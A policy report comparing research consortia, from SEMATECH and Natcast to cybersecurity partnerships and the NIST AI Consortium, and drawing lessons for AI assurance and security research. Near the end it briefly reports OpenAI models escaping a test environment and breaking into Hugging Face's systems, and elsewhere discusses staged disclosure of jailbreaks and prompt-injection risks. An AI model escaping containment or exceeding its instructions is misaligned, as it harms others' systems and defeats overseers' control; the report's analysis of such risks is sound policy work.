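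The change left SEMATECH with a factory larger than it needed. It had spent $177 million on construction and renovation in Austin, and by 1992 it was using about 60% of the factory's capacity. GAO concluded that studying suppliers carefully at the start would have directed money to the important projects sooner and might have led to a cheaper facility. SEMATECH's officials replied that a consortium must be free to change direction. Both points are reasonable, but the members could have done the purchasing study before they built the factory. Grindley, Mowery and Silverman (1994), in *SEMATECH and collaborative research*, judged the new objectives more modest than the old ones but credited them with significant tangible results.

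The new agenda suited the largest members better than the smaller ones. Mayer found that the largest already had advanced processes and mainly wanted a secure supply of good equipment, while smaller members had hoped to receive new processes from SEMATECH. The National Academies suggested that the change may have reflected the largest members' concerns. This is plausible because those members paid much more, but secrecy and the decline of the suppliers also gave SEMATECH reasons to change, so the outcome alone cannot show that large members captured the agenda.

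### Three departures and the end of federal money

In 1992, after a new chief executive arrived, SEMATECH adopted a second long-range plan. The plan aimed to shorten the time between generations of technology, use computer simulation to design processes and equipment, and connect a factory's machines and software more closely.

LSI Logic and Micron left the consortium in 1992, and Harris left in either 1992 (Flamm and Wang) or 1993 (Ham and colleagues). Harris and LSI Logic had told GAO that they had not received the returns they expected, and that they preferred the original work on manufacturing methods to developing equipment with suppliers. Harris was also the largest supplier of integrated circuits in 1991 to the Defense Department, which was paying half the programme's cost.

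The government had promised SEMATECH money for five years, until 1992, without deciding what would justify stopping or continuing. DARPA proposed to cut its contribution from $100 million to $80 million in 1993 and then make SEMATECH compete with companies and universities for project funding. Ten of the twelve remaining members indicated they would not pay more to fill the gap. AT&T said any increase would come out of its own research projects. SEMATECH officials objected that DARPA's approach would favour research ten years from use over work members could apply in two or three.

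Federal funding lasted four years longer than planned. The government and the companies agreed to end it in fiscal 1996, by which time the industry had recovered and Congress had become more sceptical of aid to particular industries. Each side had contributed roughly $850 million. After the subsidy ended, the companies contributed more than they had before. Flamm and Wang take this as a sign that the companies found the consortium worthwhile.

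### Foreign members and the risk of a shared roadmap

SEMATECH began admitting foreign firms to some projects because moving to larger silicon wafers was too expensive for its existing members alone. Chipmakers wanted to replace 200-millimetre wafers with 300-millimetre ones, which hold more chips. The new equipment looked likely to cost more than $10 billion to develop, compared with about $1 billion for the previous generation. Intel and IBM had each led an earlier change of wafer size and found that the cost exceeded the benefit of being first.

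In 1995 SEMATECH set up the International 300mm Initiative with 13 companies from the United States, Europe, South Korea and Taiwan. Each paid about $2 million for the first 18 months. The initiative grew into International SEMATECH in 1998, and the original consortium merged into it in 1999. Foreign members needed written permission to use unpublished data that SEMATECH had produced with federal money, a rule meant to satisfy critics in Washington. No Japanese firm joined. Ten had formed their own consortium, Selete, which coordinated some of its work with the Americans.

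The two consortia drew up common standards and a timetable for suppliers. Such a shared plan, called an industry roadmap, sets out what technology an industry will need and when, and it can prevent a good deal of waste. For example, equipment makers had faced ten different systems for carrying 200-millimetre wafers around a factory, and the consortia agreed to accept only two for the new wafer size.

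The timetable was wrong. Chipmakers learned to fit more circuits onto the old wafers, and a downturn that began in 1997 left them with idle factories. They postponed high-volume production on the new wafers from 2000 to 2002. Suppliers that had followed the timetable had spent $25 million or more on each machine and had few buyers, so they were worse off than suppliers that had ignored it. Ham and colleagues conclude that a roadmap can increase an industry's risk by leading companies to base their investments on the same forecast. The American initiative's members lost little because they had left the development costs to their suppliers.

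### Two consortia for longer-term research

Most of SEMATECH's projects were close to practical use. The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), which US companies founded in 1982, tried to do research further from use, in fields such as artificial intelligence and computer architecture. It too was a response to Japan, in this case to the Fifth Generation programme in artificial intelligence. MCC spent about $55 million a year, nearly all of it from companies, and planned projects lasting six to ten years.

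MCC's members wanted results sooner, and some complained that the research was producing little they could sell. By the early 1990s MCC had moved towards shorter projects and incremental improvements. The National Academies also blamed MCC's staffing for the slow transfer of results. MCC had hired a large proportion of its researchers from outside the member companies, so fewer of them could take the findings back to a member company. Members might have been more patient with long projects if their own engineers had been working on them.

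The Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC), another industry body from 1982, pays universities to do longer-term research. Member companies help choose the research, and SRC has produced industry roadmaps and run joint programmes with DARPA. A 2003 National Academies review describes how one of its branches, the Microelectronics Advanced Research Corporation, funds university centres. Under this arrangement, companies need not reveal their production methods to one another, and they gain contact with students they may later hire. Universities can also keep working on a problem after a company's priorities change, if they still have funding.

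In January 2025 the Commerce Department awarded SRC $285 million to run an institute on digital twins, computer models that mirror a real factory and help engineers improve it. More than 100 companies and academic institutions had registered when the department ended the award that December, saying it did not match the administration's priorities. According to GAO's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026), the institute closed in February 2026 and SRC laid off more than two-thirds of its employees.

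### The National Semiconductor Technology Center

Congress tried to create a larger successor to these bodies. It required the Commerce Department to establish a National Semiconductor Technology Center and, in 2022, provided $11 billion for the centre and related research. The centre was to be a public-private consortium for research, prototypes and training, with an investment fund for start-ups. The department awarded a new non-profit, Natcast, up to $7.4 billion to run it.

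Natcast's planners were thinking long term. For *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans*, Zhang (2025) interviewed five people who had overseen Natcast or sat on its board, and some of them named imec, a Belgian research centre, as the inspiration. Imec started in 1984 with only government money, and by 2024 it received 75% of its budget from industry. Natcast registered 200 member companies and academic institutions and planned three research facilities, including one for the most advanced method of printing circuits.

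In August 2025 the new administration declared the agreement void, arguing that the Department of Commerce had broken a law that bars agencies from creating corporations to act on their behalf unless Congress specifically permits it. The Justice Department had informally advised the previous administration that the plan was lawful, but later reversed its view. The Department of Commerce also objected that its previous leaders had removed the usual clause allowing the government to end a contract at will. Natcast laid off its staff and closed in September. The department recovered most of the money it had paid out, but $64.1 million had been spent on closing costs.

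The centre still formally exists, and the Commerce Department intends to run it directly under a charter of April 2026. GAO reported in August 2026 that the department had no detailed plan for meeting the law's requirements, and that as of May it had not approached the defence and energy departments or the National Science Foundation, all of which are supposed to take part. The department agreed to produce a plan.

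Meanwhile it has been giving the research money to individual companies, often in exchange for shares. Three awards in the year to July 2026 totaled $900 million. In October, NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 4 Companies* (2026) announced up to $389 million more. Such awards may produce useful technology, but they don't give rival firms a shared place to work. A former Commerce official told Zhang that many companies would probably not take part again after spending years on a body that disappeared.

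Natcast was far more exposed to a change of government than SEMATECH had been. According to the Commerce Department, nearly all of Natcast's money was federal, whereas SEMATECH's members had paid at least half from the beginning. Natcast also had only a few weeks to prepare for the end of its subsidy, while SEMATECH had years. Splitting costs evenly between the government and members might not have saved Natcast's facilities, but it could have allowed the members to continue some of its work.

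### What carries over to AI

AI developers are likely to guard their training methods as closely as chipmakers guarded their manufacturing processes. A consortium that asked them to build a safer model together would probably meet the same reluctance as SEMATECH's first plan. A founder can test this before buying a computing cluster or renting a laboratory by asking each company which results it would share and which it would use.

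SEMATECH's later approach fits AI security fairly well. AI developers all want hardware that protects model weights, and they buy chips and rent computing power from the same few suppliers. The developers could agree on specifications, test early versions in their own data centres and report the faults, much as chipmakers did with GCA's steppers. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon both develop AI models and rent out computing power. A developer might not want to describe its weaknesses to a supplier that is also a competitor, just as American chipmakers hesitated to show their designs to Japanese equipment makers.

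AI assurance is a harder case. The nearest equivalent to the equipment suppliers is a small group of outside evaluators, and developers write many of their own tests. The work also lacks a target like SEMATECH's. Engineers could check whether a production line using only American machines made working chips with 0.35-micron features, and what percentage of the chips were good, so members could agree on whether the consortium had reached its goal. AI researchers have no accepted measure of how safe a model is. If a consortium promised to make AI systems more trustworthy within five years, its members could reasonably disagree about whether it had succeeded, and each might prefer the test on which its own models did best.

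An assurance consortium should therefore start with the measurements. SEMATECH's cost-of-ownership model is an encouraging precedent, because competitors adopted it and suppliers asked for it. But it combined quantities companies already knew how to count, such as prices and spoiled wafers, whereas an assurance consortium would first have to find out which quantities predict harm.

AI consortia could probably copy the practice of lending staff more easily. Engineers on loan from AI developers could bring knowledge of how models fail in use and take new test methods back to their employers, although two years is a long assignment in a field where a model may be obsolete within months.

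SEMATECH's dues would need more adjustment. A non-profit evaluator with an income of $5 million would owe a fifth of that under the $1 million minimum, while a developer with $20 billion in revenue would reach the cap. Having evaluators and universities contribute staff time instead of cash would keep them in the consortium, but they would still have less leverage than the companies whose departure could close the programme.

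## What cybersecurity partnerships show about research on threats

Cybersecurity researchers study attackers, who read what defenders publish and adapt to it, unlike the machines and materials that SEMATECH's members studied. AI security and the part of AI assurance that deals with misuse have the same difficulty. Cybersecurity has tried at least three ways of organising such research: a US government centre that works with vendors, a European partnership in which industry advised on public grants, and an American body whose members pay for projects they choose.

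### How an attacker changes the research

Attackers benefit from spillovers too. In economic models of joint research, a leak at least lowers a competitor's costs, but a leak to an attacker helps nobody in the industry. Defenders can use a description of a software flaw to repair it, but attackers can use the same description to break in, and they are often quicker. According to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), hackers can now use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes. The security firm Mandiant said in March 2026 that patches lagged behind such attacks by an average of seven days.

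Chipmakers hid their manufacturing processes to protect an advantage, but companies often hide security flaws to avoid blame. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Pape (2026) reported a lawyer's warning that banks could expose themselves to regulators or lawsuits by disclosing flaws to a government clearinghouse. Researchers who rely on members to volunteer flaws may therefore see mostly those that members have already fixed.

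Research priorities change with each incident. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 hit more than 230,000 computers in over 150 countries, less than a year after the European partnership began. Four months later the European Commission announced plans for a larger structure, later citing WannaCry as one of the reasons. Priorities changed even faster in 2026. In June President Trump ordered a clearinghouse that would, among other things, check whether flaws reported with the help of AI were real. By August Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, thought that concern was "probably a bit outdated" because organisations had become much better at checking. Lorenc may not be impartial, since his firm runs a similar service, but a research plan that fixed every project for three years would still suit this field poorly.

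### Building defences with vendors

NIST founded the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence in 2012 with the state of Maryland and Montgomery County, where the centre has its laboratory. Congress provided about $10 million to start it. In 2014 NIST hired MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, to support the work. The contract was worth at most $5 billion over 25 years, but the first orders came to only about $29 million. Vendors contribute products and engineers instead of dues.

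A project starts with a problem that many organisations share, such as how a clinic can protect patient records on its doctors' phones. The centre's staff describe the problem and a possible solution, and ask the public for comments. NIST then invites vendors to offer suitable products. It accepts qualified vendors in each product category in the order they apply, and each one signs a CRADA. Engineers from the vendors, NIST and MITRE assemble a working system in the laboratory, and the centre publishes a free guide on how to copy it.

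For its largest guide, the centre worked with 24 companies to build 19 example systems for "zero trust" security, in which a network checks every request for access, even from inside. NIST published the final guide in June 2025, more than four years after it had described the project. The guide on patient records took three years to get from first draft to final version. Users could work from the drafts in the meantime, which matters when threats change before the final guide is ready.

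Rivals cooperate here partly because none of them owns the laboratory's network. Vendors can show that their products work together without any customer having to reveal its weaknesses. The order-of-application rule makes it hard for NIST to favour a company, though it rewards speed rather than quality. The main drawback is that the centre mostly works on problems for which someone already sells a product. Its guides show that a defence can be built, which is weaker evidence that it works than a record of fewer break-ins among the organisations that build it.

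### Europe's industry-drafted agenda

In July 2016 the European Commission signed a partnership with the European Cyber Security Organisation (ECSO), a Belgian non-profit that industry had set up the month before. ECSO (2022) describes itself as fully self-financed, with members including companies of all sizes, universities, users of security products, and national and regional authorities. Public officials also sat on its board, according to ECSO's *EU Cybersecurity Public-Private Partnership*, and its working groups dealt with certification, training and investment as well as research.

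ECSO's members drafted a research agenda, and the Commission drew on it when writing the cybersecurity parts of Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme. Researchers and companies then competed for grants in public calls. ECSO advised on topics but could not manage the EU's money. This separation gave some protection against favouritism, although members could still recommend topics they were best placed to bid on.

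The EU promised €450 million, and EUbusiness reported at the signing that industry was expected to invest three times more, which would be €1.35 billion. The European Court of Auditors put the private target at €1.8 billion in a 2019 briefing paper. That is the sum of the first two figures, so the auditors may have used the total for both sides. The table compares both versions of the target with what the auditors recorded for the first 18 months.

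| | Promised by 2020 | Recorded by end of 2017 | Share of promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU money | €450 million | €67.5 million | 15% |
| Private money, on the signing terms | €1.35 billion | €1 billion | 74% |
| Private money, on the auditors' target | €1.8 billion | €1 billion | 56% |

At the promised ratio of three to one, industry would have invested about €200 million alongside €67.5 million of public money. The recorded private investment was five times that, but the gap is hard to take at face value. It arose partly because the EU's contribution, budgeted for 2017 to 2020, had barely started, and probably also because security companies were already spending heavily on research. If their ordinary budgets counted towards the total, it is poor evidence of additionality, meaning research that happened only because the partnership existed.

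The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018) credited the partnership with starting a useful dialogue and shaping the Horizon 2020 agenda. But it found that cooperation was still limited to exchanging views on that agenda and did not seem to have led to joint work on specific industrial problems. The partnership could not combine money from the EU, national governments and companies, guarantee future budgets or provide shared laboratories. The Commission was arguing for a replacement, so it had a motive to stress these weaknesses, but most of them follow from the terms of the partnership.

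The agenda also had to serve a scattered field. The Commission surveyed more than 660 European centres of cybersecurity expertise and found many small teams, each working on a wide range of topics. Few of them worked on AI security.

The auditors criticized EU cybersecurity policy as a whole. Progress reports tended to list activities without thoroughly measuring results, and nobody had set a baseline for measuring improvement. The auditors also found that research results too rarely reached the market, partly because project teams usually broke up when their grants ended, leaving nobody to update the software. ECSO was still looking for growth money in the partnership's last year. In a letter to the Commission, ECSO (2020) proposed an investment platform of at least €1 billion.

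SwissCore's *Council reaches PGA on Cybersecurity Centres* described the planned successor as a "public-public" partnership with member states. The Commission proposed this body, the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre (ECCC), in September 2018. It moved into its permanent premises in Romania in April 2025, according to the ECCC (2026), and now evaluates proposals and signs grants itself. The EU took more than six years to get the stronger structure the Commission wanted.

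### Members who pay and choose

MITRE's technology foundation launched the Center for Threat-Informed Defense in November 2019. The centre's members are mostly companies with experienced security teams, including banks, technology firms and security vendors. They propose problems, choose which ones to study and pay for the research. MITRE's researchers then work on each project with engineers from the interested members, and the centre releases the results for free.

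Outsiders can use the results without paying, so members mainly pay for early experience with the results and influence over what the centre studies. This seems to be enough for large companies, which would otherwise have to do much of the work alone. Membership is less attractive to a small hospital that has no security researchers to send.

Most projects build on ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used. In 2020 the centre published a plan for imitating FIN6, a criminal group that steals payment card data, so that companies could test their defences against the group's methods. That year it also published more than 6,000 links between the security controls in NIST's standard list and the attack techniques they help to stop. A company can use the links to see which techniques it has no defence against.

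The centre avoids much of the disclosure problem by choosing methods that attackers already use. The FIN6 plan contained nothing new to FIN6, though it could have helped less skilled criminals. However, this approach provides little information about attacks nobody has tried yet, which are a large part of what AI researchers worry about. In 2024 the centre extended its work to AI, adding attacks on AI systems to a sister catalogue and setting up a way for companies to exchange anonymised reports of AI incidents.

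### Why exchanging warnings does not produce research

Most cybersecurity partnerships exchange warnings instead of doing research. In 1998 President Clinton encouraged American industries to set up information sharing and analysis centres, and financial firms founded one in 1999. A bank that notices an attack reports it, and the centre warns the other members, usually without naming the bank. Each warning has a label showing how widely recipients may share it.

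The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA started in 2021, added joint planning between government and large technology companies. That December, its members shared findings about a flaw in Log4j, free software used in a vast number of other programs. In January 2025, the collaborative published a guide to reporting AI security incidents, based on two exercises with AI companies.

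In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a coordination group for AI and cybersecurity. AI models had become so good at finding software flaws that they could overwhelm the people who repair them. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) explains that AI developers and providers of essential services would share the flaws they found and avoid duplicating work. The White House (2026) said that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank reports. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the group coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them.

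Reports to Gold Eagle go through VINCE, a system at Carnegie Mellon University that CISA already used for disclosing flaws. Software removes duplicates and ranks the reports, and analysts at the university's CERT Coordination Center then contact the companies that can fix the flaws. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive that this could be valuable but that the centre had too few analysts. She also objected that researchers outside the arrangement would keep scanning whatever they liked. Alex Stamos, the security chief of another software firm, saw no need for the clearinghouse, arguing that industry was already doing the job and Congress had given CISA the government's role.

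Trust is another problem. The Treasury Department leads Gold Eagle, and Moussouris pointed out that it lacks the relationships that CISA and Carnegie Mellon have built with researchers over decades. In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller (2026) reported a similar concern among experts that leaving CISA out of a separate White House task force on AI could hamper the task force's work with operators of critical infrastructure. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* cited experts who thought Gold Eagle's success would depend on whether companies were willing to contribute.

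Even if all these bodies worked perfectly, they would not produce a research programme. Warnings help people make immediate decisions, such as which program to patch tonight, and lose most of their value within days. Studying why the same kind of flaw keeps appearing, or which defences reduce losses, requires people who can spend months on one question and consistently collected data. Warnings are poor data because members report only what they notice and are willing to admit, and do not report how many systems they checked. If one industry submits a hundred reports and another submits ten, the first may be less secure or just more willing to report. The labels that restrict how warnings are shared may also stop researchers from publishing what they learn.

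Turning reports into research takes deliberate work. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense collected more than a million sightings of attack techniques from 2019 to 2021 and recorded them in a common format. Fifteen techniques accounted for about 90% of the sightings. No single warning could have revealed this pattern, which can help a company with a limited budget decide which techniques to defend against first. The result depends on what the contributors' products could detect. Moussouris urged Gold Eagle to record a baseline at the start, because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped".

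Legal protection for sharing is also temporary. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from some lawsuits when they exchange information about threats. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* warned that such exchanges may collapse without it. Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026) reported that the protections lapsed on 30 January 2026 and that Congress restored them on 3 February, but only until the end of September. A stopgap measure then extended them to 11 December. DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reported that banks, utilities and other industries want them to last until 2035.

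The law was also written for warnings and defensive measures. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, advises companies to check whether the law fully covers what they do through Gold Eagle. A consortium that wanted several years of usage records from AI developers would be even less sure of coverage, so it should put confidentiality terms in its own contracts.

### Releasing dangerous findings in stages

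Security researchers usually disclose a new flaw in stages. The finder tells the vendor privately, the vendor prepares a patch, and the public hears about the flaw once users can protect themselves. A deadline stops the vendor from stalling. The CERT Coordination Center normally publishes after 45 days, even if there is no patch.

The delay helps only while attackers don't know about the flaw. Suppose, for illustration, that they have a 1% chance of finding it each day. They would then have a 36% chance of finding it within 45 days. If AI tools raised the daily chance to 5%, the 45-day chance would rise to 90%, and the deadline would have to be cut to seven days to bring it down to 30%. As attackers get better tools, secrecy protects users for less time, and vendors have to patch faster.

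Some AI companies have staged the release of their models as well as their security findings. Gold, a CNN reporter, noted that they had held back their most advanced models so that important partners could patch flaws first. This gives defenders a head start on many flaws at once, but the company decides which partners are important.

AI research produces some findings that this routine fits and others that it doesn't. What matters most is whether anyone can fix the problem. A founder could start from rules like these:

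| Finding | Who can fix it | Who hears first | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak of models that run on developers' servers | Each affected developer | All affected developers | Full method after a short deadline |
| Jailbreak of a downloadable model | Nobody can recall existing copies | The developer and major users | The risk and possible defences, with the method only if it is already known |
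| Flaw in hardware that protects model weights | The supplier, then data centres | The supplier | Full details after operators have patched |
| Test questions about biological weapons | Nobody | Vetted testers | Overall scores and a general account of the method |

The last row is the hardest case for a consortium. A software flaw becomes fairly safe to discuss once most users have patched it, but instructions for making a weapon stay dangerous, so a deadline for publishing them would make no sense. The consortium needs to decide who may see such results before it funds the work. Otherwise, a university team could finish a project and then learn that it cannot publish.

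### Small groups and named users

The Commission found that some organisations in the field still saw cybersecurity as mostly a national security issue, to be handled in "smaller trusted circles", and it treated this as an obstacle to cooperation. Small circles make sense for the most sensitive material, though. If each member of a consortium independently has a 1% chance of leaking a document, the chance of at least one leak is 94% when 280 members receive it, roughly the membership of the NIST AI Consortium, and under 8% when eight do.

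A consortium can have a large membership and still give each dangerous project to a small group. That group might include the developers whose models are affected, a government testing centre and one or two university teams. Other members would see only the question, an outline of the method and the conclusions. The same few companies could end up joining every group and in effect running the consortium, so a founder should form a new group for each project and publish the names of its members. Separate groups can also store their material separately. Moussouris described a central collection of unpatched flaws as a "juicy target" for hackers, and a consortium that kept all its jailbreaks and stolen-weight scenarios on one server would create a similar target.

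Each project also benefits from a named user, an organisation that has agreed to try the result. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence comes close to this by starting from the needs of a particular industry. In the European programme, by contrast, many results had no one to maintain them after the grant ended. For an AI project, the user might be a hospital that wants to know whether an AI agent can be trusted with patient records. The hospital could specify which mistakes would be unacceptable, run the agent on a trial basis and count the failures. This would give researchers the usage data that developers are reluctant to share.

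A hospital would probably not volunteer for research on how agents from different developers interact, or on whether tests predict failures. A testing centre such as CAISSI could be the user for these projects, since it needs better methods whether or not anyone can sell them.

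## Choosing a legal form, members and terms

Once a founder knows what to share, the participants need an agreement they can all sign. AI bodies have mostly used four forms. Under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), members work with a federal laboratory that can contribute staff and facilities but cannot pay them. Under an other transaction agreement, a US federal agency can pay for research without following most ordinary procurement and grant rules. In an industry-led body, companies write the rules and cover the costs. In a government-seeded partnership, the state pays a few chosen partners to start work and hopes industry will add money later.

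| | CRADA | Other transaction agreement | Industry-led body | Government-seeded partnership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI case | NIST AI Consortium | Genesis Mission research awards | Coalition for Secure AI | LASR |
| Who decides | NIST, following government priorities | The Energy Department, which approves each milestone | A governing board and a technical committee | Government bodies and a few core partners |
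| Who pays | Each member covers its own work | The department, sometimes with a share from the recipient | Sponsoring companies | The government at first |
| Who owns results | Members normally keep their inventions and license them to the government | Recipients can do the same, but the government also gets rights to data | Open-source projects, for anyone to use | Depends on each partner's agreement |
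| Speed | Three months from invitation to launch | Four months from call to selection | Three projects announced at launch | Core partners in place at launch |
| Leaving | Notice under the agreement, with little money at stake | 30 days' notice from either side | A company stops sponsoring | A partner gives up its funding |

### Joining the NIST AI Consortium

Congress authorised CRADAs in 1986 to help companies and universities work with federal laboratories. The law lets a laboratory give its partners people, equipment and facilities, but not money. NIST therefore cannot use the consortium's agreement to pay a university for a year of evaluation work, and would need a separate grant.

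An applicant starts by submitting a letter of interest through a NIST web form, which NIST estimates takes about five minutes. The letter describes the role the organisation wants, its expertise, and the products, data or services it would use. Applicants should leave out trade secrets, because NIST does not treat anything in the letter as proprietary. NIST screens the applicants, selects from the complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis, and reviews new letters about twice a year. Accepted organisations sign the CRADA. If the law bars an organisation from signing one, NIST can offer it a different agreement. Individuals cannot join on their own.

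The first-come rule is simple and hard to manipulate, but a poor way to assemble a research team when many organisations apply. NIST had received over 600 letters by mid-January 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023), and then stopped accepting them. VentureBeat reported that the consortium had more than 200 members when it launched a few weeks later. NIST was still turning away new letters in June 2025 and invited them again in May 2026. A laboratory that began testing AI agents in 2024 could have had to wait two years to apply.

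NIST requires members to name everyone who works on the consortium's research, even people who help temporarily or never deal with the other members. A new person cannot start until NIST has returned a signed amendment to the agreement. NIST therefore knows exactly who is taking part, which is useful for security, but the rule is awkward for a university whose students join and leave projects every term.

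The agreement's limits on publicity go beyond the fixed wording for describing membership. Members may repost NIST's announcements on social media, but not other people's. A member planning an opinion piece sends the draft to the consortium's staff, who clear it with NIST's press office.

In 2024 VentureBeat reported that members had to pay $1,000 a year. NIST's current instructions to applicants mention no fee, and PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026) describes joining as free. NIST has probably dropped the fee, though applicants can confirm this in the agreement it sends them. Even if 280 members still paid it, the fee would raise only $280,000 a year, and the consortium depends far more on the staff time, data and models that members contribute.

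NIST has given the consortium's six task groups fairly specific jobs. The zero-draft group, for example, is writing a preliminary standard for checking that an AI system meets its design requirements and is good enough for its intended use. The BENGAL group, which works with IARPA, studies misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. Another group supports a toolkit for ARIA, NIST's programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI.

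Members can do most of this without revealing much about their own systems, so it suits a body open to any qualified organisation. Such a body is less suited to studying failures that can be seen only in a developer's private records.

Work on national security has separate rules. According to PolicyRisk, NIST alone decides who may join the groups doing this work and can impose extra security requirements, and NIST planned to settle the terms for classified work only after the relaunch. A company that joins mainly for this research is therefore not guaranteed a place in it.

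NIST also keeps control of the overall programme. It can change the consortium's activities as government priorities change, and it gives the complete list of activities only to members. When NIST renamed the consortium and revised its scope in May 2026, existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. A member that refused would presumably have had to leave.

### Paying for research with other transaction agreements

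An agency funding research can negotiate an other transaction agreement almost from scratch. It can pay for finished stages of work rather than for hours and materials, and it can adjust the ownership terms for companies that would refuse the standard ones. The drawback is that the parties have to negotiate every term left open.

Kraprayoon chose this form in a June 2025 proposal that the Federation of American Scientists published. DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) would jointly lead a consortium of government, AI companies and universities. Companies that traded model access for research help would keep full commercial rights to what the consortium produced, while the government could use it for its own purposes. If the members could not agree on such terms, they could pool their patents and license them all through one contract.

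Kraprayoon argues that agencies could start without a new law by moving 5–10% of their existing AI research money to assurance and security, although the programme would begin on a smaller scale. Choosing DARPA and the NSF as leaders makes sense because DARPA is used to risky projects with military uses and the NSF to basic research at universities. But the proposal leaves open what happens if the two agencies disagree about a project, and a founder would want that settled in writing.

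Part of Kraprayoon's idea appeared six weeks later in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan recommended a research programme, led by DARPA with CAISI and the NSF, on understanding AI systems, controlling them and making them resistant to attack, but it did not create the consortium Kraprayoon had described. According to NIST (2026), the plan also called for a meeting place for AI measurement research, but assigned that role to the existing NIST consortium. The proposal and the plan overlap considerably, though their dates are too close together to show that the proposal influenced the plan.

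The Energy Department has since used other transaction agreements on a large scale for the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI. The programme has its own consortium, which MeriTalk describes as a single point of access for finding partners, coordinating bids for funding and signing agreements. TechWerx administers the consortium. RTI International, a research non-profit, manages TechWerx under a partnership intermediary agreement, a contract for linking a federal agency with outside businesses and researchers. Joining the consortium is therefore separate from winning a research award, and the department uses other transaction agreements for the awards.

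Genesis resembles Kraprayoon's proposal in what it asks of companies. By July 2026, partners had committed more than $800 million through the consortium, according to the Department of Energy (2026). Host (2026) reported in *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* that Google was giving $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models. The department had chosen its first 278 projects, of which companies led only 19. In one of those, Siemens Energy was to receive $120,000 of a $469,000 award, and Los Alamos National Laboratory $250,000. An executive at Thoughtworks, a consultancy that wanted to join, told Host that companies were investing now in the hope of revenue later.

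Genesis, however, is meant to produce scientific discoveries, and assurance is a small part of it. One of its working groups deals with developing and validating AI models, and FedScoop listed model reliability among the groups' concerns.

The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) could be adapted for assurance research. They divide a project into milestones. The team's members have 30 days to sign an agreement with one another that covers, among other things, who will own the results. The members then prepare the data and build a model. The department accepts or rejects each piece of work within ten business days and pays within 30 days of a proper payment request. After six months, it reviews whether the project should continue.

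The 30-day deadline is a useful remedy for the slow negotiations that Mowery found in CRADAs, and the department supplies templates to make it achievable. Milestones suit research whose end point the parties can describe in advance. "Three laboratories run the same test on the same model and get similar scores" would be a good milestone, but "explain why models deceive their users" would not. For more exploratory work, the department offers a version of the agreement that reimburses costs instead.

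### Bodies that companies run themselves

The Coalition for Secure AI began in July 2024 with 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024) reports that it operates under OASIS, a non-profit that already oversaw several dozen open-source projects. A new group with an established host does not have to set up its own legal entity. The coalition has a governing board, and a committee of experts from industry and universities supervises the technical work.

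Companies can join a consortium at different levels. In the Coalition for Secure AI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Google, IBM, Intel and PayPal were the founding "premier sponsors", and OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon were among the other founders. Tiers let small companies join cheaply, but if the top tier comes with board seats, the companies that pay the most also choose the projects. SEMATECH avoided this, at least formally, by giving each member one vote.

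The coalition's founders also agreed to limit what it would study. THE Journal's *Industry Group Tackles AI Safety and Security* reported that the charter covers theft of models, corrupted training data and malicious instructions hidden in a model's input. It excludes misinformation, hallucinations, hateful content, bias and the use of models to write malware or phishing messages. These limits probably helped rival companies agree, since they differ over what their models should refuse to say. But the limits also leave out much of AI assurance, including some of the misuse that governments worry about most.

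The Frontier Model Forum does some of that work, with workstreams on biology, cybersecurity, nuclear risks, AI security and companies' safety frameworks, according to its website. The Forum admits only companies that build the most capable models, and a group this small can reach agreement more easily and exchange more sensitive information. Its narrow membership also means that the firms under study govern the body that studies them, and no university or government takes part in its votes.

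Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance has a broader membership. Its founders include Cisco, Cloudflare, Hugging Face, IBM and Salesforce, and its mission is to give defenders open tools they can trust and control, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026). Muncaster reported that the alliance builds on earlier Linux Foundation security projects and will focus on finding, fixing and disclosing flaws in AI products.

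Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were missing at the launch. All three had helped to found the Coalition for Secure AI and sat on the Frontier Model Forum's board, so they were not avoiding security groups in general. One possible reason for their absence is that the alliance campaigns for access to open models, while these companies mostly sell closed ones. That cannot be the only reason, because Microsoft also sells access to closed models and belongs to all three bodies.

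Their absence matters more for some projects than for others. The alliance can scan open-source code for flaws without OpenAI, but it would have to study failures of OpenAI's models from the outside. A few days before the launch, OpenAI had revealed one such failure, in which its models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief of Exabeam, told Muncaster that the leading developers needed to take part and that the industry needed rules on liability for agents that exceed their instructions.

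For each project, a founder can address this by listing the organisations whose systems or records the research needs and starting only once they have signed, however many other members have joined.

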